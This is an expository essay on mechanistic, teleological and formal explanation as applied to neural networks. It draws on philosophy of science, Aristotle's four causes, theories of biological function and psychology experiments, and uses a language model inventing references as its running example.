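# Mechanistic, Teleological and Formal Explanation of Neural Networks

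## The three kinds of explanation, and the neural networks they are applied to

Mechanistic, teleological and formal explanation are three ways of answering a "why" question. A mechanistic explanation cites the parts, processes or proximate causes that produce a thing. A teleological explanation cites its function, purpose or goal, and a formal explanation cites the kind of thing it is. Philosophers have distinguished these kinds of answer since Aristotle, and psychologists have tested how people use and rate them. People also give these kinds of answer when explaining why a neural network, the sort of trained program behind ChatGPT, behaves as it does.

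Suppose a student asks for sources from a language model, a neural network that produces text, and the reply cites a paper that does not exist. A mechanistic explanation might be that components inside the network that respond to the format of a reference raised the probability of a plausible author, title and year. A teleological explanation might be that a complete-looking reference served the goal of satisfying the student. A formal explanation might be that the model is a language model, and language models produce probable text whether or not it is true. These are sketches, and each would need its own evidence.

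In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They estimated that 146,932 references to non-existent works entered those archives in 2025, extrapolating the trend they measured up to August to the rest of the year.

### Three answers about one organism

An experiment in psychology gives a cleaner example, because the researchers could stipulate all the facts. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, described invented organisms and artefacts to participants. One was the glenta, an ocean microorganism. Light-seeking photoreceptors control its motion and make it rise towards the surface during the day, and time at the surface helps it replenish its oxygen. The participants then read a question about a single glenta: why does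 it rise to the surface during the day?

The formal answer was that it is a glenta, and glentas rise to the surface during the day. The mechanistic answer was that light-seeking photoreceptors control its motion and make it rise. The teleological answer was that rising helps it replenish its oxygen. Some participants instead saw a circular answer, that some things can rise to the ocean's surface, which is phrased like an explanation but doesn't give a reason.

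The description of the glenta gives a short causal chain (photoreceptors, rising, oxygen), and the question is about the middle link. The mechanistic answer cites the link before it, the photoreceptors. The teleological answer cites the link after it, the oxygen. This seems odd, since an effect comes too late to produce its own cause, and philosophers have had to work out how such an answer can explain anything. The formal answer cites the kind of thing the specimen is, a glenta, instead of a link in the chain. It can look almost as empty as the circular answer, and whether it explains more depends on how the kind and the property are connected.

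All three answers can be true at once, and they draw on the same stated facts. They differ in the regularity each picks out, and so in the predictions they support. Suppose a second microorganism is hidden behind a screen. Someone who holds the formal explanation will want to know whether it is a glenta, someone who holds the mechanistic explanation whether it has the photoreceptors, and someone who holds the teleological explanation whether it needs to replenish oxygen. The participants' ratings of the answers shifted with the kind of prediction they expected to make.

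The artefacts in the experiment followed the same pattern. Its supplement, *Contextual Utility Affects Explanation Evaluation*, describes the blato, a computer with a "junma chip" that makes floating-point calculations fast, which lets games run faster. A reader can easily supply a purpose, because an engineer presumably put the chip in to speed up games. A trained neural network is also an artefact, but no engineer put its working parts in place one by one, so it is much less clear what would justify a teleological explanation of any one part.

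Terms vary between fields. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) lists "intentional", "purposive" and "functional" as other names for teleological explanation, and "causal" as another for mechanistic explanation. "Formal" here comes from "form", meaning what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and does not refer to formal logic or mathematical proof.

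### Explanandum and contrast class

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Specifying it takes care, because the same sentence can express several questions. In an example from Vasilyeva and colleagues, one person may wonder why kangaroos have long tails rather than short ones, and another why they have long tails rather than long front paws. The alternatives the questioner has in mind form the contrast class, and a good answer has to explain why the actual outcome occurred rather than one of those alternatives.

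Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, writes a contrastive question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q the foil. In his example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either act.

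Miller, following the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, distinguishes three ways the foil can differ from the fact. One can contrast two properties of one object, asking why the model gave an invented reference rather than a real one or an admission that it knew of none. One can also contrast two objects. In the tests reported in *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invalid references ranged across thirteen language models from 14.23% for DeepSeek to 94.93% for Hunyuan. Why does Hunyuan invent so many more than DeepSeek? The answer "because it is a language model" fails for the same reason Elizabeth's warmth did, since it is true of both. A formal answer would have to name a narrower kind that includes only one of them. Lastly, one can contrast an object with itself at another time, asking why a model invents references at the end of its training that it did not invent halfway through.

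Researchers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Most of those Miller surveys think it does, and that listeners infer the foil from tone and context when the speaker leaves it out. Van Bouwel and Weber say that some questions ask about a plain fact, usually out of curiosity, and that the answer to such a question is an unbroken causal chain. Contrastive questions are generally easier to answer, because the answer need only give a difference between the two cases. For example, to explain why a classifier labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, although having six legs does not make an animal a beetle.

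### Neural networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by way of many simple units, or neurons, which stand in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before and computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where f is a fixed, simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers w are the weights, and b is a further adjustable number, the bias. The result a is the unit's activation. Weights and activations play different parts in any explanation: the weights stay the same from one input to the next once training is over, while the activations change with every input.

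A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a separate procedure picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. An invented reference therefore takes many runs, one for each token of the author's name, the title and the year.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each position in the text, and every layer adds to the values in that list. Some of the additions come from units like those above, which work on each position separately, and others come from attention heads, which move information between positions. For a given position, an attention head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that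 sum to one, and adds in information from those positions in those proportions. A head might, for instance, carry information about a surname forward to the position just before the title.

Training sets the weights. It needs a measure of error, the loss, which for a language model is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 0.5 the loss is about 0.69; if it was 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

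new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step many times, and no one chooses any individual weight.

Developers generally train a language model in stages. Pretraining, the longest, uses the loss just described on an enormous body of text. Later stages often include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from people's judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Pretraining and reinforcement learning favour different things, so what a trained network is "for" may depend on which of them one considers.

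### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability is the study of what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. In its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study weights and activations. They look in particular for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

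The name "mechanistic interpretability" suggests that the field offers only mechanistic explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build that restriction into their definition. They require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, be something that could turn out false, and trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output. They explicitly distinguish this from explanation by purpose. Their definition is a proposal, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of "mechanistic description".

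Unlike a neuroscientist, a researcher who has a network's files knows every weight exactly, can read off every activation, and can repeat any run. The researcher can also use the weights and the list of operations to calculate the output probabilities for any input. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network works. They could not say, beyond pointing to the weights, how a network tells a cat from a dog.

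The full list, on their account, lacks compactness. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and someone who knows the rules understands how to play. A person would learn much less from a list of good replies to every position, even though it would produce the same moves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression, with the caveat that a shorter description is not always better, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The description has to be in terms that a person can use. The numbers inside a network rarely are. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that a network's inputs and outputs may stand for something recognisable, but the variables in between typically have no interpretation.

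The contrast class suggests another reason. A full record of the computation behind the invented reference describes an unbroken causal chain, so it meets Van Bouwel and Weber's standard for answering a question about a plain fact. But the student was more likely asking why the model gave this reference rather than a real one. The record contains whatever made that difference, mixed in with billions of multiplications that would have gone much the same way in either case.

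A very short description can also fail. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "re-description fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that describing a language model as predicting the next token or multiplying matrices settles what mechanisms it contains. Both descriptions are true of any such model, whatever it has learned. The formal answer about the invented reference may fail in the same way if "language model" there means only "something that predicts tokens".

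Lillicrap and Kording (2019) took seriously the possibility that a trained network has no useful description of intermediate length. They argued that nobody has found a compact set of rules for strong play at Go, and that much of what a capable network stores is miscellaneous fact about a complicated world. They recommended explaining the network's architecture, loss and learning rule, which can be described briefly. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful and argues that some description shorter than the list of all weights and activations should be possible, though it may not be satisfying. Researchers have since described circuits for several narrow tasks, so the pessimism of 2019 no longer holds in every case. How far such descriptions extend to the whole of a large model is still an open question.

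### What there is to explain about a network

The "that" in "Why does the network do that?" can refer to things of very different sizes. The invented reference alone involves at least five things to explain.

| Explanandum | A question about invented references |
|---|---|
| One output | Why did the model give this title in reply to this request? |
| A recurrent behaviour | Why does the model invent references again and again, on many topics? |
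| A component | Why does this attention head draw on surnames earlier in the text? |
| A capability | Why can the model write a correctly formatted reference at all? |
| A class of models | Why did all thirteen models in *GhostCite* give some invalid references? |

An answer to one of these questions seldom answers another. A complete account of how one invented title came about doesn't establish whether the next came about in the same way, or explain why one model's rate is 14% and another's is 95%. No row belongs to only one kind of explanation, either. For example, one can ask what computation makes the attention head pick out surnames, what that contributes to the model's predictions, and why the head draws only on earlier text. The last question has a formal answer: it is an attention head in a model that predicts the next token, and such heads have no access to later positions.

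Some questions that seem to be about the network are about something larger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which returns probabilities for the next token, from the system around it, which picks the tokens and may also run searches or call other programs. The student was using a system, so if it had a search tool and failed to use it, part of the explanation may lie outside the network. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues counts references that survived in finished papers, so it also depends on what human authors failed to check.

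Current methods suit some of these explananda better than others. According to Barez and colleagues, most techniques for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, and it is still hard to summarise the computations behind a behaviour that spans many tokens, such as making up a reference.

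## What philosophers say makes each kind explanatory

A true and closely related fact may still fail to explain something. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow isn't why the pole is that tall. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives both examples, concludes that explanation is tied more closely to causation than to prediction. That suits mechanistic explanations, since they cite causes. It's less clear how a teleological explanation helps by citing the oxygen a glenta will take in later, or how a formal one helps by citing the fact that the creature is a glenta.

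### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle thought that we know a thing only when we grasp why it is so, and in the *Physics* he listed four kinds of answer to the question "why?" For a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze and the formal cause is the shape. The efficient cause is the source of the change, which most people would say is the sculptor, and the final cause is what the statue is for, such as commemorating a victory.

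The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* points out that Aristotle preferred to name the art of bronze-casting, rather than the sculptor, as the efficient cause of a statue. The art determines the steps, which are to make a model, prepare a mould, then melt the bronze and pour it. Each step is for the sake of the statue, and one can see this without knowing what the sculptor wanted or believed. Aristotle could therefore explain plants and animals the same way, although nobody planned them.

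Some of Aristotle's opponents thought that material and efficient causes were enough. On their view, rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water. It may make the corn grow, but it doesn't fall in order to do so. An opponent could say the same of teeth. They grow by material processes, and it is luck that the front ones can tear food and the back ones can grind it. Animals with suitable teeth live and the others die. Aristotle replied that teeth grow this way regularly, and that luck does not explain a regularity. The imagined opponent's argument is close to modern biology, but it leaves out inheritance. If the survivors pass on the shape of their teeth to their young, useful teeth appear regularly without anyone aiming at them.

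Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, trace the types of explanation that psychologists study to Aristotle's list of causes. Efficient causes correspond to mechanistic explanation. Material causes partly correspond to it too, because what a part is made of often determines what it can do, though nobody would say that wood causes a table. Final causes correspond to teleological explanation, and formal causes to explanation by kind.

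The match is loosest for form. Stein explains in *Causation and Explanation in Aristotle* that a form is an essence, meaning whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Aristotle's examples include the 2:1 ratio of an octave, the soul of a living body and the constitution of a city. Someone who says "because it is a dog" names the kind but doesn't state its essence. A modern reader might also classify some of these forms differently. The octave seems to call for a mathematical explanation, and a constitution is an arrangement of parts, which could belong in a description of a mechanism.

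Modern lists also separate form and end, which Aristotle held are often the same in natural things. A child develops towards being a grown man, for example, and that is also the form the child comes to have. He did not think that everything has an end, and held that an eclipse of the moon has none. Where there is an end, he ranked it above the material. Builders place the bricks and beams as they do for the sake of the house, so the end comes first in the explanation and determines what material is needed. Scientists today tend to reverse his ranking, and usually expect anyone who explains something by its purpose to identify the causes behind that purpose.

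Scholars also dispute whether "cause" is the right translation of Aristotle's word *aitia*. Some prefer to speak of four "becauses", since few people now would say that a ratio causes an octave. Stein stresses that Aristotle, unlike most recent philosophers, did not treat causation and explanation as separate subjects. For Aristotle, to explain something was to cite its *aitia*.

### Entities, activities and organisation

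*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) bases its modern account of mechanisms on neurobiology and molecular biology rather than on levers and cogs. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things that act, and activities are what they do. Both are necessary. Penicillin, for instance, makes pneumonia go away through its activity, and naming the drug alone leaves that out.

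Their main example is how one nerve cell signals another. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. This works only if the cells are close together, the molecules fit the receptors and the stages happen in the right order. Describing all this explains the signal because it shows how each stage produces the next. If the description is written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow whose activity nobody can specify marks a gap in the explanation.

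A mechanistic explanation has to describe how the parts are organised as well as list them. The mass of a heap of sand is just the sum of the masses of its grains, so swapping two grains doesn't change it. But a clock works only if its parts are in particular places and move at particular times. A general law may describe a phenomenon without explaining it. The ideal gas law can be used to calculate how much a gas will expand when heated, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it only describes the expansion. An explanation would have to describe the molecules and what they do.

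Mechanistic explanations can be etiological or constitutive, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* with a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. An etiological explanation describes how the worm evolved and developed this response. A constitutive explanation describes what happens inside the worm when it responds. Receptors turn the touch into an electrical signal, two neurons named ALML and ALMR pass it on through other networks to the motor neurons, and the muscles contract. For a neural network, an etiological explanation would describe the training, and a constitutive one the weights and activations.

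A constitutive explanation needs a specific phenomenon to explain. On Craver and colleagues' account, the worm has mechanisms only for the particular things it does, and a part that matters for one of these may be irrelevant to another. A researcher therefore needs some way to tell which parts belong to the mechanism for backing away.

### The mutual manipulability test

Craver's answer, published in 2007, was the mutual manipulability test. Let S be the whole system and X a candidate part. X's activity belongs to the mechanism for something S does if:

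1. X is a part of S;
2. some change to X's activity changes what S does;
3. some change to what S does changes X's activity.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the ALML neuron belongs to the mechanism for backing away. The neuron is inside the worm, so the first condition holds. The researcher then silences the neuron and touches the worm's head. If the worm backs away less or not at all, the second condition holds. The researcher then leaves the neuron alone, touches the head so that the worm backs away, and records the neuron's activity. If the activity changes, the third condition holds.

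An experiment in only one direction can mislead. Stopping someone's heart stops them from reading, but getting them to read has little effect on their heartbeat. This suggests that the heart keeps the reader alive but isn't part of the mechanism for reading. In the other direction, blood flow in the brain rises when people do a mental task, but the rise alone doesn't show that blood flow explains how they do it. Craver offered the three conditions as sufficient, so a part that fails the test may still belong to the mechanism. For example, silencing a part might have no effect because a spare one takes over.

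The test's idea of a change comes from James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, that theory says one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first would change the second. An ideal intervention affects the second only through the first. This requirement is a problem for the third condition, because the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing away, so nobody can change the whole first and thereby change the part. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) describes the conflict between Woodward's theory, Craver's test and the common view that wholes and their parts do not cause one another. It proposes treating such interventions as "fat-handed", meaning that a single action changes the whole and the part together.

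Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, objects that the test is symmetrical, which is the same problem as with the flagpole and its shadow. If the relation consisted only in being able to change each by changing the other, the worm's movement would explain the neuron's firing as well as the firing explains the movement.

Craver and colleagues reply that the test was always meant to provide evidence that something is a component, not to define what a component is. They say that touching the worm's head changes the input to the process, and the researcher can then look for what happens between the touch and the movement. On their view, a component is something that lies on the causal path between the two. Their revised test, "matched interlevel experiments", also requires the experiments in the two directions to match.

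Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new test keeps the spirit of the old one without its confusions. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* accepts that the new test removes the incoherence, but argues that it also removes the special relation between part and whole, leaving only intermediate causes. This loss may not matter to a researcher who just wants to know which parts are relevant, since the experiments still help with that, but it matters more to anyone who thinks that explanation by parts is different from explanation by causes.

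### What the heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise with every beat, but only pumping seems to be what a heart is for. A philosophical account of functions has to explain the difference.

Larry Wright proposed a formula in 1973. The function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions. It is a consequence of having a heart, and animals have hearts because hearts pump. The noise a heart makes is also a consequence of having a heart, but it isn't why animals have hearts. This is true even when the noise is useful, such as when a doctor uses it to detect disease.

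Lombrozo and Vasilyeva explain that, on Wright's view, mentioning a purpose is shorthand for a causal process that has already happened. The first condition therefore doesn't require backward causation, though it can seem to, because a heart has to exist before it can pump. With actions, the process usually includes an intention. If someone makes a detour to a café to get coffee, the intention to get coffee comes before the detour. The explanation is still good if the café turns out to be shut, even though there is then no later coffee that could have caused the detour.

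The process behind an organ is longer. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva use the example of a zebra's stripes, which are there because the stripes of earlier zebras gave them camouflage. Similarly, the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, which helped those animals survive and reproduce, and their young inherited the genes for growing a heart. Each cause comes before its effect, since an animal alive today has a heart because earlier hearts pumped. The sentence "it is there because it pumps" obscures this because it doesn't distinguish today's heart from earlier ones.

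In 1976 Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. In his example, a scientist is running chlorine through a rubber hose when the hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks her out before she can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, since she would otherwise have mended it, and the escape of gas is a consequence of the leak. The leak therefore meets both of Wright's conditions, but letting out gas is not its function.

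Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this result by being stricter about the process behind the "because". For Neander, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. Millikan's account also covers other things that people or organisms copy, including words. Philosophers call these selected functions. The leak keeps itself in existence for a while, but it has no selected function, since it isn't a copy of earlier leaks that spread because they let out gas.

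Defining function by past selection explains what it means for a part to fail. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping because its history hasn't changed, so it is failing to do what it is for. The drawback is that function then depends entirely on history. In a thought experiment of Donald Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living man. On this view, the copy's heart would have no function, even though it would pump as well as the original's.

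Critics also object that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, long before anyone knew about natural selection, so he could not have meant anything about selection. Neander replies that she is analysing what modern biologists mean by "function". Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, not analysing what anyone means by the word. Similarly, people could talk about water long before chemists found out what it is.

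Robert Cummins (1975) thought that this line of work started from the wrong question. When biologists say that the heart's function is to pump, he argued, they are explaining how the body moves oxygen and food around, not why there are hearts. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, whatever the part's history. Machamer and colleagues similarly describe functions as roles in a mechanism. Other philosophers call these causal-role functions.

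The two accounts treat the same hearts differently. On Cummins's account, the swamp man's heart has a function because it contributes to his circulation. A stopped heart contributes nothing, so it's harder to say what it is failing to do. The heart's noise plays no part in circulation, but it helps explain how a doctor with a stethoscope can diagnose a patient, so it has a causal role relative to that capacity. Some philosophers think this account gives functions to too many things. A tumour, for instance, contributes to the body's capacity to die of cancer. Cummins replies that some analyses explain more than others. He holds that an analysis is more interesting the more the capacities of the parts differ in type from the capacity of the whole, and the simpler they are by comparison.

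A causal role describes how a part helps the system work now, so it belongs in a constitutive explanation, but only a selected function explains why the part is there. For example, if an attention head carries surnames forward to a later position in the text, researchers can look for its causal role by testing what it contributes to the finished model's prediction of the next token. Saying that the head has a selected function means that training made or kept it this way because of that contribution. That is a claim about the past, so it needs different evidence.

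### Why "because it is a dog" can explain something

Formal explanations can seem to explain nothing. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. "It has four legs because it is a dog" may seem just as repetitive if having four legs is part of what people mean by "dog". If it isn't, the answer may seem to report only that most dogs have four legs.

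The psychologists Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham argued for a third possibility. Some properties have what they call a principled connection to a kind, meaning that members have the property because they are members of that kind. Others have a merely statistical connection. Most dogs have four legs and most barns in the United States are red, but "it has four legs because it is a dog" sounds acceptable, whereas "it is red because it is a barn" sounds wrong. How common the property is therefore can't be the whole difference.

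The two connections also lead to different expectations about exceptions. A three-legged dog lacks something it ought to have, but a green barn does not. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, 2021) found that people draw this inference even about invented animals. They concluded that a furless blick has something wrong with it when told that something "has fur because it is a blick", but not when told only that almost all blicks have fur. The "because" sentence is therefore more than a tautology, since it gives the reader a new expectation.

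Prasada and Dillingham explain principled connections as a relation between a whole and its parts. Having four legs is one aspect of being a dog, and we can understand why a part is there by seeing which whole it belongs to. They point out that even redness can support an explanation once the whole includes it: "Why is that red? Because it is a red barn." Lombrozo and Vasilyeva admit that this explanation isn't great, but say it isn't tautological, because it places the source of the colour in the barn and so rules out a red light shining on it.

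That defence shows that people treat formal explanations as informative, but they could be wrong to do so. A stronger defence would identify something about the kind itself that accounts for the property. Dogs share an ancestry and a way of developing, so someone who learns that something is a dog can infer facts about its legs, teeth and heart. Barns share much less. But if these shared causes are what make the explanation good, "dog" may just stand in for them, and the formal explanation starts to look like a mechanistic one with the details missing. Prasada and Dillingham tried to separate the two by asking people to rate explanations that cited "the essence of a dog", but Lombrozo and Vasilyeva report that the wording was awkward and the results inconclusive.

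On this view, the answer "because it is a language model" helps explain the student's invented reference if inventing references has a principled connection to being a language model. It explains much less if the two merely happen to go together in the models that companies have built so far.

### Mathematical explanations and logical guarantees

Mathematical explanations are easy to confuse with formal ones. Marc Lange's best-known example is a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Lange (2013) argues that her failure is more inevitable than the laws of nature could make it, since no change in those laws would let her succeed.

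A mother cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. This explanation does not mention what kind of thing the mother is, and it would be the same for a machine. It also allows no exceptions, unlike an explanation that appeals to a thing's kind, since a dog may have three legs and still be a dog. A single explanation can combine kind membership with mathematics, for instance when it identifies a network as belonging to some class and then applies a theorem that holds for every network in that class. The theorem explains the result, and belonging to the class makes the theorem apply.

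In computer science, "formal explanation" often means something else again. João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and others use logic to find a set of input features that guarantees a classifier's answer. Suppose a program refuses someone a loan. If their income and debts alone make refusal certain, whatever their age and address, then income and debts form such a set. Writing v for the applicant's actual values, f for the classifier, c for its answer and A for the set of features, the requirement is:

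for every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in A, then f(x) = c.

The set must also contain no feature that one could drop without losing the guarantee. "Formal" here refers to the proof that the guarantee holds. The proof shows which input features were enough for the answer, but it doesn't describe the classifier's working parts or what kind of thing the classifier is.

### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

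People who study minds and machines often use one of two other schemes. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information, using a cash register as one of his examples. The computational level describes what the register does, which is add, and why addition is the right operation. Buying nothing should cost nothing, for example, and the order of the goods should not affect the total. The level of representation and algorithm describes how the register adds, perhaps by writing numbers in decimal form and working from the rightmost digit with carrying. The implementation level describes the wheels or electronics that carry out the steps.

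Daniel Dennett's scheme describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts a chess computer's move by working out what its circuits will do according to the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and predicts that it will do what the program is supposed to do next. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out which move such a player would make. Dennett held that if one can reliably predict something's behaviour from the intentional stance, it really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense of those words that matters. Many philosophers think that having beliefs and desires requires more than this.

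| Level or stance | Nearest kind | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marr: computational | Teleological | It gives the task and why it suits the situation, but not why the system came to do it; the argument for addition is partly mathematical |
| Marr: algorithm | Mechanistic | It gives the steps, but leaves open which physical parts carry them out |
| Marr: implementation | Mechanistic | A list of the hardware doesn't explain the sum unless one knows which step each part carries out |
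| Dennett: physical | Mechanistic | One could predict from physics alone without picking out any working parts |
| Dennett: design | Teleological | It can also rest on kind, as when someone expects a clock to ring because it is an alarm clock |
| Dennett: intentional | Teleological | It cites goals, but beliefs and desires may also be causes of the behaviour |

Neither Marr's levels nor Dennett's stances include a separate category for explanation by kind, and both schemes classify something other than kinds of explanation. Marr's levels are descriptions of one system at work, so they leave out etiological explanations and the history that selected functions depend on. Dennett's stances are strategies that a person can adopt or drop depending on how well they predict. As the barometer example shows, successful prediction is not enough for explanation, so the success of the intentional stance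 in predicting a machine's behavior does not settle whether a goal explains that behavior.

### Whether all good explanations are causal

If every good explanation works by citing causes, then mechanistic, teleological and formal explanations are three ways of describing causes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers of mechanism hope to fit teleological and intentional explanations into a broadly causal view. They have a good case for teleological explanations, because an intention comes before the action and a selected function depends on a history of selection. In both cases, causes make the explanation true. Formal explanations would also fit if naming a kind is a way of pointing to causes that its members share.

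Even mathematical explanations may depend partly on causes. Carl Craver and Mark Povich noticed that Lange's examples can be reversed. If the mother did share all her strawberries equally among three children, then she did not have 23, but the equal sharing does not explain why. The arithmetic is the same in both directions, so something besides arithmetic must determine which direction is explanatory.

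Hilary Putnam described a board with a round hole and a square hole, and a square peg that fits through the square hole but not the round one. The shapes and sizes of the rigid peg and holes can explain this, and a full account of the atoms and forces would add nothing that most people want to know. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva say that people disagree about whether this geometrical explanation is non-causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that theories built on interventions can allow for non-causal explanations.

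The mechanists' own explanations also challenge the view that all explanation is causal. David Lewis insisted that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so speaking a sentence doesn't cause someone to speak its first half. Craver and colleagues accept this and infer that a neuron's firing cannot cause a movement that it is part of. If so, a constitutive explanation relates a whole to its parts by something other than causation. One response is to call an explanation causal whenever it shows where a thing fits among causes, including those inside it as well as those before it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "causal" in this broad sense, which makes the claim that all good explanations are causal easier to defend but less informative.

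A pluralist can accept that every purpose has causes and still hold that a teleological explanation gives information that a mechanistic one leaves out. In an example from William James, Romeo will reach Juliet whether he has to climb a wall or find some other way. If we know his goal, we can predict that he would look for another route if someone blocked the one he took, which we could hardly predict from a description of that route alone. A reductionist will answer that some mechanism in Romeo explains his persistence by making him look for another route. That seems right for Romeo, but another lover might persist because of a quite different mechanism, and the teleological explanation would cover both.

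Lombrozo and Vasilyeva find the evidence in this dispute less conclusive for formal explanations than for teleological ones, though they think the part-whole account is a serious alternative to a causal one. Their evidence is about how people understand such explanations. People might accept "because it is a dog" without any view about causes, even if shared causes make it a good answer.

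## Experiments on how people judge the three kinds

Philosophers argue about whether purposes and kinds really explain anything, but psychologists can measure how good people find such explanations. In the experiment with the glenta, Vasilyeva and colleagues recruited 412 people online and described 16 invented organisms and artefacts to them. Each participant rated one explanation of each item from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Four of these explanations were mechanistic, four teleological, four formal and four circular. The researchers asked participants to rate how good an explanation was rather than whether it was true.

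Mechanistic explanations averaged 7.07 and teleological ones 7.15. If people valued the two equally, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time (p = 0.53). Formal explanations averaged 3.56 and circular ones 1.88.

These figures count against the claim that people prefer mechanistic explanations to every other kind. Participants rated mechanistic explanations far above formal ones, but they rated teleological explanations just as highly. Participants also disagreed somewhat, as those who rated mechanistic explanations higher tended to rate teleological ones slightly lower (a correlation of −0.19).

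Participants rated formal explanations higher than circular ones, but still well below the middle of the scale. The use of invented items may partly explain the low ratings, since someone who reads that glentas rise to the surface can't tell whether the connection between being a glenta and rising is principled or merely statistical.

### When an explanation suits the task

Vasilyeva and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people value an explanation more when it helps with what they are about to do. Three groups of participants knew that after each rating they would have to predict whether a hidden object had the same property. One group would learn whether the object was of the same kind, another whether it had the same cause inside it, and another whether it had the same function. A fourth group only rated explanations. The mean ratings were:

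| Basis for the prediction | Formal | Mechanistic | Teleological | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 | 2.04 |
| Cause | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 | 1.85 |
| Function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 | 1.97 |
| No prediction | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 | 1.63 |

Each kind of explanation scored higher under its matching task than it did on average under the other two tasks. The difference was about 0.45 points for formal explanations, 0.4 for mechanistic ones and 0.6 for teleological ones. All three differences were statistically significant, but small compared with the 3.5-point gap between formal explanations and the other two kinds.

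People who were going to predict from kinds rated mechanistic explanations as highly as people who were going to predict from causes. The whole difference comes from the group thinking about functions, who rated mechanistic explanations lower, so "boost" is also a slightly misleading word here. Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that reasoning about causes and reasoning about functions compete, so that doing one makes the other kind of explanation seem worse.

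A task might also change which question people think they are answering. The second experiment guarded against this by stating the contrast class. For example, participants read about the uniory, a refrigerator with a "martion sensor" that lowers the temperature when food is about to go bad, which keeps the food fresh longer. The question was why it lowers its temperature, as opposed to not lowering it. The 496 participants played a museum assistant who had to work out how to group the exhibits, what produced their features, or what the features were for.

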